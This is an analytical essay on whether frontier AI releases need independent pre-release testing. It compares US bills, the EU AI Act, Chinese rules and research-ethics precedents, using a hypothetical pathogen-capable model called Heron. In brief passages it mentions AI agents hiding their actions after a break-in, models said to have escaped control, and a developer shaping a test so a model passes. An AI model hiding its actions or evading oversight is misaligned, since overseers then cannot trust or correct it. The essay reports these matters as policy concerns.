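Government evaluators would not depend on the company to rehire them, but they would answer to politicians, which is already a worry at the existing institute. Putting testers inside several companies at once would also take many expert staff. That may help explain why most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so a law passed in spring 2027 would put most of the system in place in autumn 2028. The Secretary would, however, get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately after enactment.

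None of these proposals is close to passing. On 16 September, ten members of Congress, including Trahan, Obernolte and Beyer, urged House leaders to act at once after the Hugging Face attack (Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills cleared by committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Maloy is the only Republican who formally supports any of the three current proposals, but Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January.

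### What Washington does before a release today

President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Allison Mollenkamp reported in CQ Roll Call. The reviews added to the testing agreements that developers had already signed with the Commerce Department's institute. On paper, then, the company could release Heron in the United States now without first showing it to the federal government.

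No federal statute imposes a general approval requirement, but practice may be stricter. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's approval requirement would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach, though this is a passing remark by journalists. A company that wants government contracts or good relations with the White House might well hesitate to release a model that federal reviewers had objected to. If that is how the reviews work, developers already face a kind of licensing, without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that a decent statute would contain.

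### Who supports which bill

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, safety and consumer groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow (ARI 2026). They accused AI companies of releasing products that endanger users and of not being fully open about unreleased models that had escaped control. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that states could add to.

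Two days before the letter, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft by Senate negotiators. The draft combined the power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. The groups refused to give up state laws in return for a tougher federal regulator.

They were more divided over the July FRONTIER Act, which failed two of the letter's three tests because it displaced state audit laws and left companies to write most of their own rules. ARI gave its verdict in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, was warmer, praising the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public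 Knowledge also backed the bill, though its Nicholas Garcia wanted binding rules during development, before deployment and afterwards, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. A forum analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, described the bill as "still a visibility bill at heart", but one with "a big stick attached". That seems about right, since the examiner's report mostly informs people and the "stick" is the emergency order.

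Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that the company's business interests were behind it. But Anthropic has previously given other reasons for preferring lighter rules. When California debated SB 1047 in 2024, the company objected to letting the state enforce detailed safety rules before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It wanted companies to face consequences if their precautions failed. A year later it endorsed SB 53, which relies on disclosure, while saying that it would prefer a federal law.

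OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has taken both sides on licensing. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal rather than a patchwork of state laws. In December 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", as quoted by Hashim and colleagues. That goal is general enough that supporters of any of the three current bills could endorse it.

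Trade associations have made a similar case against state rules. Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would discourage innovation and the open release of models. The July FRONTIER Act suited industry better because it offered what its sponsors call a "national, risk-based framework" (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office counted "industry stakeholders" among the bill's supporters. Keeping their support may be harder with the revised version, because it would leave companies facing stronger state laws as well as a federal regulator.

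### The European Union

Heron could also go on sale in Europe without official approval, but the company would have to do more first. Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model and to carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming, but the developer's own staff may do all of this.

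The requirement for external testing comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests.

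The code has two exceptions. A company need not use outside evaluators if it can show that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it looked early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

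The first exception avoids repeating a full evaluation for each small update. But the company makes the comparison, and Heron's maker might compare Heron with its predecessor on the test that leaves out the laboratory steps. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company that offered poor access and a tight deadline might get no applicants and so qualify for it.

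Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate models itself, either to investigate a systemic risk or if the company's documents do not settle whether it complies. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

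The Commission can require testing after a model is released, but the European system does not require an examiner's consent beforehand. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, including those that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

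### China

China has required official clearance for public chatbots and similar services since 2023. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launching.

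The company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Under a 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national standard, the company had to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, draw at least 1,000 of them at random and get acceptable answers to 90% of those drawn. It also had to show that the model refused questions it should refuse and did not refuse too many harmless ones. The regulator's provincial office then reviewed the paperwork and put its own questions to the model before passing the file to the national office.

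Heron might well pass. Most of the 31 risks concern a model's output to the public, such as incitement against the state, discrimination, or breaches of privacy and copyright. A company could score well on all of them without anyone checking whether its model can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the company could run Heron internally for months before it had to file anything.

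## Is releasing an AI model an experiment on the public?

A researcher who wants to give 50 volunteers an untested pill must first persuade a committee that the study is worth its risks. In the United States, the company that built Heron could offer it to millions of people without persuading anyone. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) makes the same contrast with the iPhone: Apple simply launched it, whereas a new cancer drug would have needed a decade of trials. A textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, concludes that anyone who favours strict ethical controls on medical experiments should favour them for experimental technology too. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

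1. Releasing a system whose effects nobody knows is an experiment on the people it affects.
2. An experiment on people needs review beforehand by someone other than the experimenter.
3. The people an AI release affects have not consented to it, and most of them could not.
4. So the law should require outside review of AI releases.

Consent matters here because it gives people a chance to protect themselves by refusing a risk once it has been fully explained. When nobody asks for their consent, a reviewer may be their only protection.

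### Why medicine requires review

Doctors in Nazi concentration camps experimented on prisoners who could not refuse. In 1947, the judges who convicted some of those doctors at Nuremberg set out a code for research on people, which begins with voluntary consent. The code did not stop abuses elsewhere. From 1932 to 1972, in what became known as the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service watched untreated syphilis progress in several hundred poor Black men in Alabama and kept them from effective treatment long after other patients were getting it. The study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code and for eight years after the World Medical Association adopted its own principles in Helsinki.

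Newspapers exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress created a national commission on research ethics. The commission's *The Belmont Report* (1979), which the US health department still publishes, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means that people should enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. Beneficence means minimising possible harms and maximising possible benefits. Justice means that researchers should not concentrate risks on people just because they are easy to recruit or manipulate. The best evidence for making review compulsory is that American doctors had admirable principles throughout the years between Nuremberg and 1972, yet the study continued.

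American universities and hospitals apply these principles through ethics committees called institutional review boards. A researcher submits a plan covering the study's purpose, procedures and risks, the people it will recruit and the wording of the consent form. The board can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse, and it can halt a study that goes badly. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the latest revision of the Helsinki principles, requires that the committee approve research before it begins and be able to resist pressure from the researcher and the sponsor.

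However, the review board often belongs to the researcher's own university, and US rules require only one member from outside the institution. Medical research therefore needs a reviewer who is independent of the study, while AI bills go further and call for an outside examiner. A developer could cite this precedent to argue for an in-house review board.

*What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) lists seven requirements: social or scientific value, valid methods, fair selection of participants, benefits that justify the risks, independent review, informed consent and continuing respect for the people who enrol. The paper gives two reasons for independent review. The desire to finish quickly, win funding and advance their careers can distort the judgement of even well-meaning researchers. Review also assures the public that researchers are not misusing some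 people for the benefit of others.

Both reasons apply to Heron. The people deciding whether its biological weapons test was hard enough have spent months building the model and want to see it released. But a conflict of interest is a reason for review whether or not the release is an experiment, so a supporter of compulsory review could drop the claim that it is an experiment and weaken the argument only slightly. Emanuel and colleagues also treat independent review as a way to limit such conflicts, and accept that other procedures may achieve the same result. An opponent of compulsory audits could argue that making developers pay for any harm is one such procedure.

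### Whether a release counts as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental by this definition, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Van de Poel starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it.

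ChatGPT was experimental in this sense when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The company called it a "research preview" and asked users for feedback. A small update to a chatbot today is closer to the familiar bridge. Van de Poel allows for mixed cases. After fifty years of nuclear power, he considers it no longer experimental in some respects, but still experimental in storing waste for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, people have plenty of experience with chatbots that draft emails, but none with one that can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a pathogen. The first premise therefore supports reviewing new abilities much more strongly than it supports reviewing every release.

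According to Mollen's *LLMs beyond the lab* (2025), language models are harder to assess in advance than most products. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) may miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, and test conditions rarely match ordinary use. Larger models may also have abilities that smaller versions did not show, though researchers dispute how real this effect is.

This supports the first premise but weakens the conclusion. If only real use reveals what a model does, an examiner who studies it before release will miss much of what the developer missed. Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually and watching what happens, an approach that depends more on monitoring than on a judgment made before release.

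Some philosophers object to calling new technology an experiment. Mollen sets the idea aside to study actual tests of AI in real settings, and cites critics who think the idea is irrelevant or too broad to be useful for analysis. They have a point. If Heron could help someone kill thousands of people, that is reason enough to examine it, whatever we call its release. The label is more useful for harms that nobody has predicted, because people who think they are running an experiment will at least look at the results.

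### The legal definition of research

American law would not usually count a product release as research. The Common Rule, the regulation that protects people in federally funded studies, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", as quoted by the Social Security Administration. A company that releases a model to sell subscriptions has a different purpose, even if it learns a lot from its customers.

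The Belmont commission likewise wrote that a treatment does not become research just because it is new or untested. But it added that radically new procedures should undergo formal research at an early stage. In a footnote, it declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a successor body. The Belmont Report therefore gives little support to either side.

The Food and Drug Administration defines research differently from the Common Rule, according to a guide from Marshall University. Under the agency's rules, research is any experiment that involves a test article, such as a new drug, and one or more human subjects. The rules apply even if the drug company isn't seeking general knowledge, and even if it pays for the trial itself.

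A definition based on purpose also produces strange results. Koko, an online mental health service, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help write messages to people seeking support. According to Downes.ca, Koko's founder argued that the rules on informed consent did not apply because he did not plan to publish the results. But publication does not change how much a message can help or hurt a distressed person.

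### The Facebook study

Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University to test whether people take on the emotions expressed in their friends' posts. The software hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden at a given viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, the software hid a similar proportion of posts at random.

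People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words, and about four more negative words per 10,000. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The differences were real but tiny. The study would probably have attracted little criticism if the researchers had asked people first.

The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the outcry focused on two complaints: users had agreed only to the standard terms of service, and the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. The researchers had written that accepting Facebook's data use policy counted as informed consent. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, objects that Facebook added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment.

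Cornell's review board had decided that the study fell outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, understood that the board had approved the use of a "pre-existing dataset", Retraction Watch reported. But the paper credits all three researchers with designing the study, so the two from Cornell were involved before any data existed. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma (2014), confirmed that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule. Verma was still concerned that the company might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

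The study meets even the narrow legal definition of research, but it escaped review because of who ran it. An objector could take this as evidence that society does not accept the second premise. Companies constantly test prices, layouts and ranking systems on their customers, and few people want a committee to approve each test. But the gap could equally be a fault in the law. The Laboratorium's *Three Letters About the Facebook Study* (2014) called on the journal, the federal research-protection office and the Federal Trade Commission to take the lead on rules for corporate experiments.

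Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* recounts a backlash against the critics, led by the ethicist Michelle Meyer. Meyer and colleagues warned that condemning the study would drive such experiments underground. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on publication, because Facebook could have run the same experiment, used the results to keep people scrolling, and told nobody. A review duty for AI should therefore depend on what a model can do or how many people it will reach, so that a company cannot escape it by keeping its findings secret.

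European law already requires private companies to provide some of these protections. Mollen describes rules in the EU's AI Act for real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The tester must get informed consent, protect vulnerable people and submit a plan to the authorities. But the rules apply only to trials before a product goes on the market, so the company does not need the same consent from people who encounter the finished product.

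Ethics review can also fail to protect the people being studied. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich admitted that they had secretly used AI to post arguments on the forum site Reddit. Their accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university's ethics committee had approved the study, RNZ (2025) reported, and the forum's users found out only after the researchers had finished collecting data.

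### Users and bystanders

People who open a chatbot have at least chosen to use it. That falls well short of informed consent as Emanuel and colleagues define it, which requires people to understand the purpose, risks and alternatives and to decide freely. But customers accept many risks without such a detailed explanation, and they use ordinary software such as spreadsheets without signing a consent form. An adult who tries a new chatbot, knows it makes mistakes and can stop at any time has little reason to complain about the lack of a form.

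Bystanders have much more reason. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, there were reports of students handing in its work as their own. Raicu wrote in *ChatGPT and the Ethics of Deployment and Disclosure* that OpenAI seemed not to have considered students and teachers among the people it would affect. Teachers who had never used ChatGPT still had to work out whether students had written their own essays. Mollen adds that people cannot easily avoid a system an employer or government office is trying out. In Heron's case, the bystanders include anyone an attacker might infect.

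Asking permission from everyone a technology might affect would not work. Van de Poel points out that a developer could not identify them all, and that any one of them could veto the technology, however much everyone else stood to gain. If the risks are unknown, the developer also cannot give people the information they would need to decide. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with approval by "democratically legitimized bodies". Van de Poel also thinks people should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, so that a majority cannot simply impose the risks on a minority.

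Van de Poel's adaptation of medical research rules to technology is awkward for supporters of private audits. It replaces the ethics committee with democratic approval, and an auditor hired by the developer has no democratic mandate, however expert. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, fits this framework better than the Illinois audit. A defender of the Illinois law could reply that elected legislators chose the audit, which gives it some democratic authority, though the legislators never considered Heron in particular.

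Existing ethics committees could not easily take over the job. They approve study plans with a set number of participants and an end date, and a product release has neither. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that they also focus on direct effects on participants more than on later uses of the research. Under the Common Rule, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a research risk. A board that reviewed Heron this way might ask whether the model upset its users but never consider the people a user could poison.

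### Staging, monitoring and stopping

Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions for a responsible experiment with technology. They are moral obligations that stronger reasons can override, and van de Poel does not want them used as a checklist. Five apply most directly to a release like Heron's.

| Condition | What it would mean for Heron | Nearest rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways of learning first | test the hardest laboratory steps before release | EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it |
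| Monitor the risks | look for misuse and report it | incident reporting in California, New York and Illinois |
| Scale up deliberately | start with a few thousand vetted users | no general requirement in those three states |
| Be able and willing to stop | keep the power to withdraw the model | the European Commission's power to order a recall |
| Get democratic approval | a public body decides on the release | the MONITOR Act |

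Developers already know how to release a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four increasingly large versions over nine months and looked for misuse along the way. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 users has about a 95% chance of turning up at least one case. If it affects one user in a million, the chance is about 0.3%. A staged release is therefore a good way to discover that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it would probably miss that the chatbot could help a rare murderer start an epidemic. Somebody has to test directly whether the model can help with the laboratory steps, because the first case of harm could be the epidemic itself.

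Monitoring helps only if the developer can act on the results. Mollen doubts that a company can redesign a language model in response to each bad outcome, as it might a toaster or a car. The company can still add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model, as long as the model runs on the company's own computers. If it lets anyone download the model, it loses that power because it cannot recall the copies. The condition about stopping therefore counts most heavily against publishing a dangerous new model for download. A yearly audit might not examine that decision until after the copies had spread.

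Clinical trials often have stopping rules, which state in advance what result will end the study. A similar rule might require the company to suspend access to Heron if testers showed that a novice could use it to complete a dangerous procedure. Setting the rule before release matters because the company will find it much harder to agree on one once millions of customers are paying.

The FRONTIER Act would ask an examiner to weigh Heron's benefits against its risks. Van de Poel would require only a reasonable expectation of social benefit, provided that the other safeguards are in place, because people rarely know the benefits or risks of a new technology well enough to weigh them. This avoids the false precision of multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed death toll, but it gives an examiner less reason to reject a useful model with a small chance of causing a disaster.

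The Illinois audit is a compliance check, so it would do little to meet these conditions. A regulator would come closer to what research ethics requires if it limited the launch to 3,000 vetted users, saw the incident reports and could order a halt, even without an auditor visiting the company.

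## Can taking part in safety research be a duty?

Research ethics is mostly about protecting people from researchers, but several bioethicists think people also have a duty to help with research. If a patient can have a duty to give blood for a study, the developer of a powerful AI model might have a duty to let safety researchers examine it. Such a duty would support compulsory testing even if releasing a model is not an experiment. But the bioethicists were writing about patients, and some parts of their argument are stronger for companies while others are weaker.

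### Why patients might owe researchers their help

Much of the debate responds to John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, who gave two arguments in *Scientific research is a moral duty* (2005). One is that people who can probably prevent serious harm with a reasonable burden to themselves should do so, because by standing aside they accept responsibility for what happens. Medical research prevents serious harm, and much of it needs volunteers. Harris thinks that even someone who hates needles should agree when asked for a blood sample to help study a disease that nobody they know is ever likely to get.

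The other argument is based on fairness. Almost everyone in a rich country has benefited from vaccines, antibiotics and other products of past research. People who accept these benefits but leave the burdens of research to others are free riders. The duty covers only well-designed research with a realistic prospect of important benefits, and a person who has just been through a burdensome experiment may leave the next one to somebody else.

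Iain Brassington criticised both arguments in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*. He argued that patients are not free riders, because they already pay for medical progress through taxes and insurance. He also argued that even if joining a study is a way of rescuing people, other ways, such as paying for food or health care, may be more urgent. Chan and Harris replied in *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (2008) that someone who pays 50p towards a £10 ride has still underpaid, and that money cannot replace volunteers when a study is short of them. They compare the taxpayer to a swimmer on a beach where everyone has helped pay for a lifeguard. If the lifeguard leaves and somebody starts to drown, having paid does not excuse anyone on the beach from helping. Brassington answered in *Defending the duty to research?* (2011) that this defence was not powerful.

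The lifeguard example shows that payment doesn't always discharge a duty, but the people on the beach can see a particular person drowning, while a potential research volunteer usually can't see any particular person who needs their help. In *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* (2007), Shapshay and Pimple agree that research is an important social good, but think Harris has established only an "imperfect" duty, which leaves people free to choose when, where and how they help. On this view, someone who volunteers at a food bank and turns down every drug trial has done nothing wrong.

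Inmaculada de Melo-Martín objected in *A Duty to Participate in Research* (2008) that both sides had mostly ignored the social context of research. That context can affect who benefits. For example, a poor patient might reasonably ask why they should help test a drug that only wealthier people will be able to afford.

### Research as a public good

Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer, in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (2009), agree with Harris that there is a duty to participate but reject both of his arguments for it. They argue that a general duty to do good would demand far too much, including most of people's money, and would not single out research. They reject the free-rider argument because a new volunteer doesn't reduce what existing volunteers have to do. When neighbours raise money for a speed hump, each one who pays reduces what the others owe, but a patient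 who joins a trial doesn't spare other patients any blood tests.

Schaefer and colleagues argue that medical knowledge is a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can practically be kept from using it. Since people benefit whether or not they contribute, they tend to contribute too little. By one estimate the paper cites, raising the share of cancer patients who join trials from 5% to 10% would cut the usual time to finish a study from about four years to one. Schaefer and colleagues conclude that people should take part in medical research unless they have a good reason not to.

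They argue that the duty applies to a poor patient only if that patient gains more from medical research overall than he or she would lose by taking part. They think this is likely, because new treatments eventually become cheap. Patents don't defeat the argument, since a patent covers the drug while the knowledge of what it does is open to all. But they concede that an unpublished result is not a public good, which matters a great deal for AI audits.

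*Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* offers a hypothetical contract as another basis for the duty. Nobody knows what medical care they will need, so everyone has a reason to agree to a system in which people take part in research.

### A moral duty and a legal one

Most people think they should keep promises to their friends, though no country prosecutes those who don't. Taking part in safety research could likewise be a moral duty that the law doesn't enforce.

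Harris thinks the state could in principle go further and compel people to take part in research, as it compels them to serve on juries. A British citizen called for jury service must usually attend for at least ten days and can be fined for staying away. Harris argues that the case for compulsion is at least as strong for research as for justice, because research saves far more lives. Still, he would use compulsion only as a last resort, and he doubts that it would ever be fair to conscript particular people into very risky studies.

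Schaefer and colleagues want to change the culture but not the law. They accept that the law can make people contribute to some public goods, such as by paying taxes for defence or having catalytic converters in their cars to reduce pollution. They reject legal compulsion for medical research because they think people should be able to decide what happens to their own bodies, even when they decide wrongly. Compulsory vaccination can be an exception, but they see no comparable emergency in medical research.

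### Where public health already compels

Disease reporting goes further than either proposal. In many countries, a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis or measles must report the case to the health authorities, even if the patient objects. The patient gives up information but undergoes no extra procedure. *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* notes that researchers sometimes use patients' data without consent, for example when asking everyone is not feasible or nobody can trace the data to a person.

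The World Health Organization states in its guidelines on public health surveillance (WHO 2017) that people have an obligation to contribute their data, without being asked for consent, if officials need a complete and reliable set and have protections in place. Everyone is likely to benefit from knowing where a disease is spreading, and the data may become useless if too many people opt out.

The protections matter because reporting has hurt people. Until the 1960s, newspapers regularly printed the names and addresses of people with feared diseases. During the HIV epidemic, gay sex workers and people who injected drugs suffered discrimination when details of affected groups became public, even where officials kept names confidential. WHO therefore tells governments to secure the data, watch for harm and report the results to the communities concerned. It also says officials should not share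 identifiable data with agencies likely to use it against the people it describes.

That last rule makes it harder to model AI audits on disease reporting, because the Illinois audit report goes to the attorney general, who can sue the company. A developer could argue that the public health precedent supports only confidential reporting to a body with no power to punish. But a patient with tuberculosis has usually done nothing wrong, whereas a company that skips its own safety test has. The developer has a better case for protection when it reports an accident it could not have foreseen, and punishing such reports would probably discourage them.

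A developer is more like a doctor than a patient. If a customer uses a model to plan an attack, the company is often the only other party that knows, much as a doctor may be the only person who knows about a case of measles.

### Carrying the argument over to developers

None of these bioethicists wrote about AI developers, so applying their arguments to companies is a reconstruction. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, comes closer to the subject. It treats AI safety as a duty that AI labs share with public bodies and with companies that build applications. A version of the argument for developers would go like this:

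1. Anyone who can prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost should do so.
2. Anyone who benefits from a shared practice should contribute a fair share to it.
3. Outside examination of AI models helps prevent serious harm and produces knowledge that others, including developers, can use.
4. Examiners need the developer's cooperation to do it properly.
5. So a developer should cooperate unless it has a good reason not to.
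6. The law may enforce this duty if no right as strong as a person's right over their body stands in the way.

Harris's premise about harm is controversial for patients, because many people think that failing to help a stranger is less serious than injuring one. That question doesn't need to be settled for a developer, because the company that built Heron created the danger, whereas the needle-hating volunteer did not cause the disease. The company's duty is more like that of a manufacturer with a possibly dangerous product than that of a patient.

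This also answers Shapshay and Pimple. A patient may be free to help a food bank instead of joining a drug trial, but a factory that might be poisoning a river can't refuse a water test on the grounds that it donates to a hospital. Likewise, funding a university laboratory would not make up for a developer keeping examiners away from Heron.

But the comparison with a manufacturer creates a problem for supporters of outside testing. Manufacturers ordinarily have a duty to make sure their products are safe, and they can often do that with their own staff. Supporters therefore also need to argue that the company's own tests are not good enough. That claim is plausible, given the company's conflict of interest, but it has little to do with a duty to take part in research.

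**Money is a poor substitute for access.** Developers might raise Brassington's objection, saying that they already pay for safety research through their own safety teams and grants to outsiders. Chan and Harris's reply is stronger here than it is for patients. A trial can usually replace a lost volunteer, but only OpenAI could supply the agents' transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in, and no amount of money given to METR or Redwood Research would have replaced them.

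WHO's worry about people opting out is also more serious when there are so few participants. One missing patient makes almost no difference to a survey of a million people, but a refusal by one of six developers removes a sixth of the field, and quite possibly the developer that most needed examining.

**The free-rider argument is stronger for companies than for patients.** Schaefer and colleagues rejected the argument because one patient's participation does nothing for the others. But one company's participation can help a competitor. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and only one waits two weeks for outside testing. It may lose customers to the other. If both wait, each still pays for its own testing, but neither falls behind. This favours a law over a voluntary promise, because a law can make both companies wait.

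But it can do so only where the law applies. An American rule might leave a careful American company two weeks behind a foreign one that skips the tests. That is a reason to keep testing quick and to seek similar rules abroad, but a very short delay isn't a strong reason to go without testing.

The contract argument applies less well to AI developers. Patients can agree to share the burdens of research partly because none of them knows who will fall ill. But a developer knows a good deal about how careful it is compared with its rivals, so careless developers have the least reason to agree.

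**Secrets increase the burden of taking part.** A volunteer's blood sample is of little use to other patients, but a copy of a model's weights could save a competitor a fortune, and a thief could run the model without its safeguards. The burden on a developer may therefore be much larger than that of giving blood, and Harris's argument applies only when the burden is reasonable. This is a reason for secure rooms, vetted examiners and limits on what they can take away. It doesn't justify keeping examiners out altogether, just as the sensitivity of medical records doesn't justify leaving tuberculosis cases uncounted.

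**Private findings are not a public good.** If examiners discover a new way that agents hide their actions and publish it, every developer can look for the same behaviour. If they tell only the company, the public-good argument as Schaefer and colleagues state it gives very little reason to compel the examination. The most dangerous findings about Heron should stay secret, because a detailed account of how Heron helps with a pathogen would help an attacker.

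Schaefer and colleagues' example of a public good that the state may enforce, clean air, suggests a way round this problem. A catalytic converter produces no knowledge, but it protects everyone who breathes the air. An examination that leads the company to fix Heron protects bystanders in the same way, even if nobody else reads the findings. The catalytic converter is therefore a better model for AI testing than the clinical trial, though the comparison justifies an examination only if somebody acts on the results.

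The main objection to forcing people into medical research doesn't apply to companies, because they have no bodies. Much of the worry about fairness also disappears, because a law on frontier developers applies to companies that chose a profitable and risky business, not to citizens drawn from a list. De Melo-Martín's concern about context looks quite different here too, because the company that bears the burden also collects the revenue.

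An examiner who reads a company's internal messages may see employees' private remarks, and chatbot transcripts can include customers' medical or legal problems. Employees and customers have a real claim to privacy, which an examiner can usually respect by removing names or reading only the relevant records. Owners also have property rights, but the state already overrides those for tax and restaurant hygiene inspections.

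Moral persuasion is also less promising with companies than with patients. Schaefer and colleagues hope that slogans such as "do your part" will change how patients think. An executive may well have a conscience, but must also answer to shareholders and compete with rivals who may not share the same scruples.

The reconstruction holds up fairly well, but mostly because developers create risks and compete with each other. The specifically medical idea, that people who benefit from research owe it their participation, gives it less support. The argument also doesn't show which kind of examination the law should require.

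### Five conditions for using compulsion

In *Public Health Ethics*, Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) set out five conditions for justifying a public health policy that overrides something else people value, such as liberty or privacy. The policy must probably work (effectiveness), and its benefits must outweigh what it overrides (proportionality). The same goal should not be achievable by a less troubling policy (necessity), and officials should intrude as little as they can (least infringement). They should also explain the policy to the people it affects (public justification). Those who want to use force carry the burden of proof and need good reasons, but they don't necessarily have to try every alternative first.

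Their examples come from screening for disease. They reject compulsory HIV tests for the whole population but consider mandatory screening of donated blood "easily justified". A model that will be released to millions of users is more like donated blood than like a blood donor, because testing it means examining a thing rather than a person, and the people who receive it can't check it for themselves.

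They also describe early calls to test all pregnant women for HIV, made before doctors knew of a drug that reduced transmission to the baby. In their view, those proposals failed all five conditions. Testing for a danger is much harder to justify when nobody can act on the result.

Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that two of the five conditions, necessity and least infringement, are the same. A policy counts as necessary if no equally effective policy is less morally objectionable, and any policy that passes this test also infringes as little as possible. They add that this test can't be used to choose between two policies when the more intrusive one also works better, so the choice has to be based on proportionality.

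The verdicts below apply the conditions to two mandates meant to prevent catastrophic harm: a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois, and red-teaming by outsiders before a model's release.

| Condition | Yearly compliance audit | Red-teaming before release |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | unproven, and limited by the company's own rules | more promising, but depends on what testers can find and who acts on it |
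| Proportionality | probably met, because the cost is low | depends on the danger and the delay |
| Necessity | probably met for now | depends on how often developers refuse or restrict voluntary tests |
| Least infringement | met | depends on the design |
| Public justification | mostly met | possible, but not with secret criteria |

#### The yearly audit

The audit's weak point is effectiveness. It could catch a company that skipped a promised test, but Heron would pass. No one has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois act, and New York City's experience with auditing hiring tools is discouraging. The audit would be much more likely to meet the effectiveness condition if its only goal were to make companies keep their published promises.

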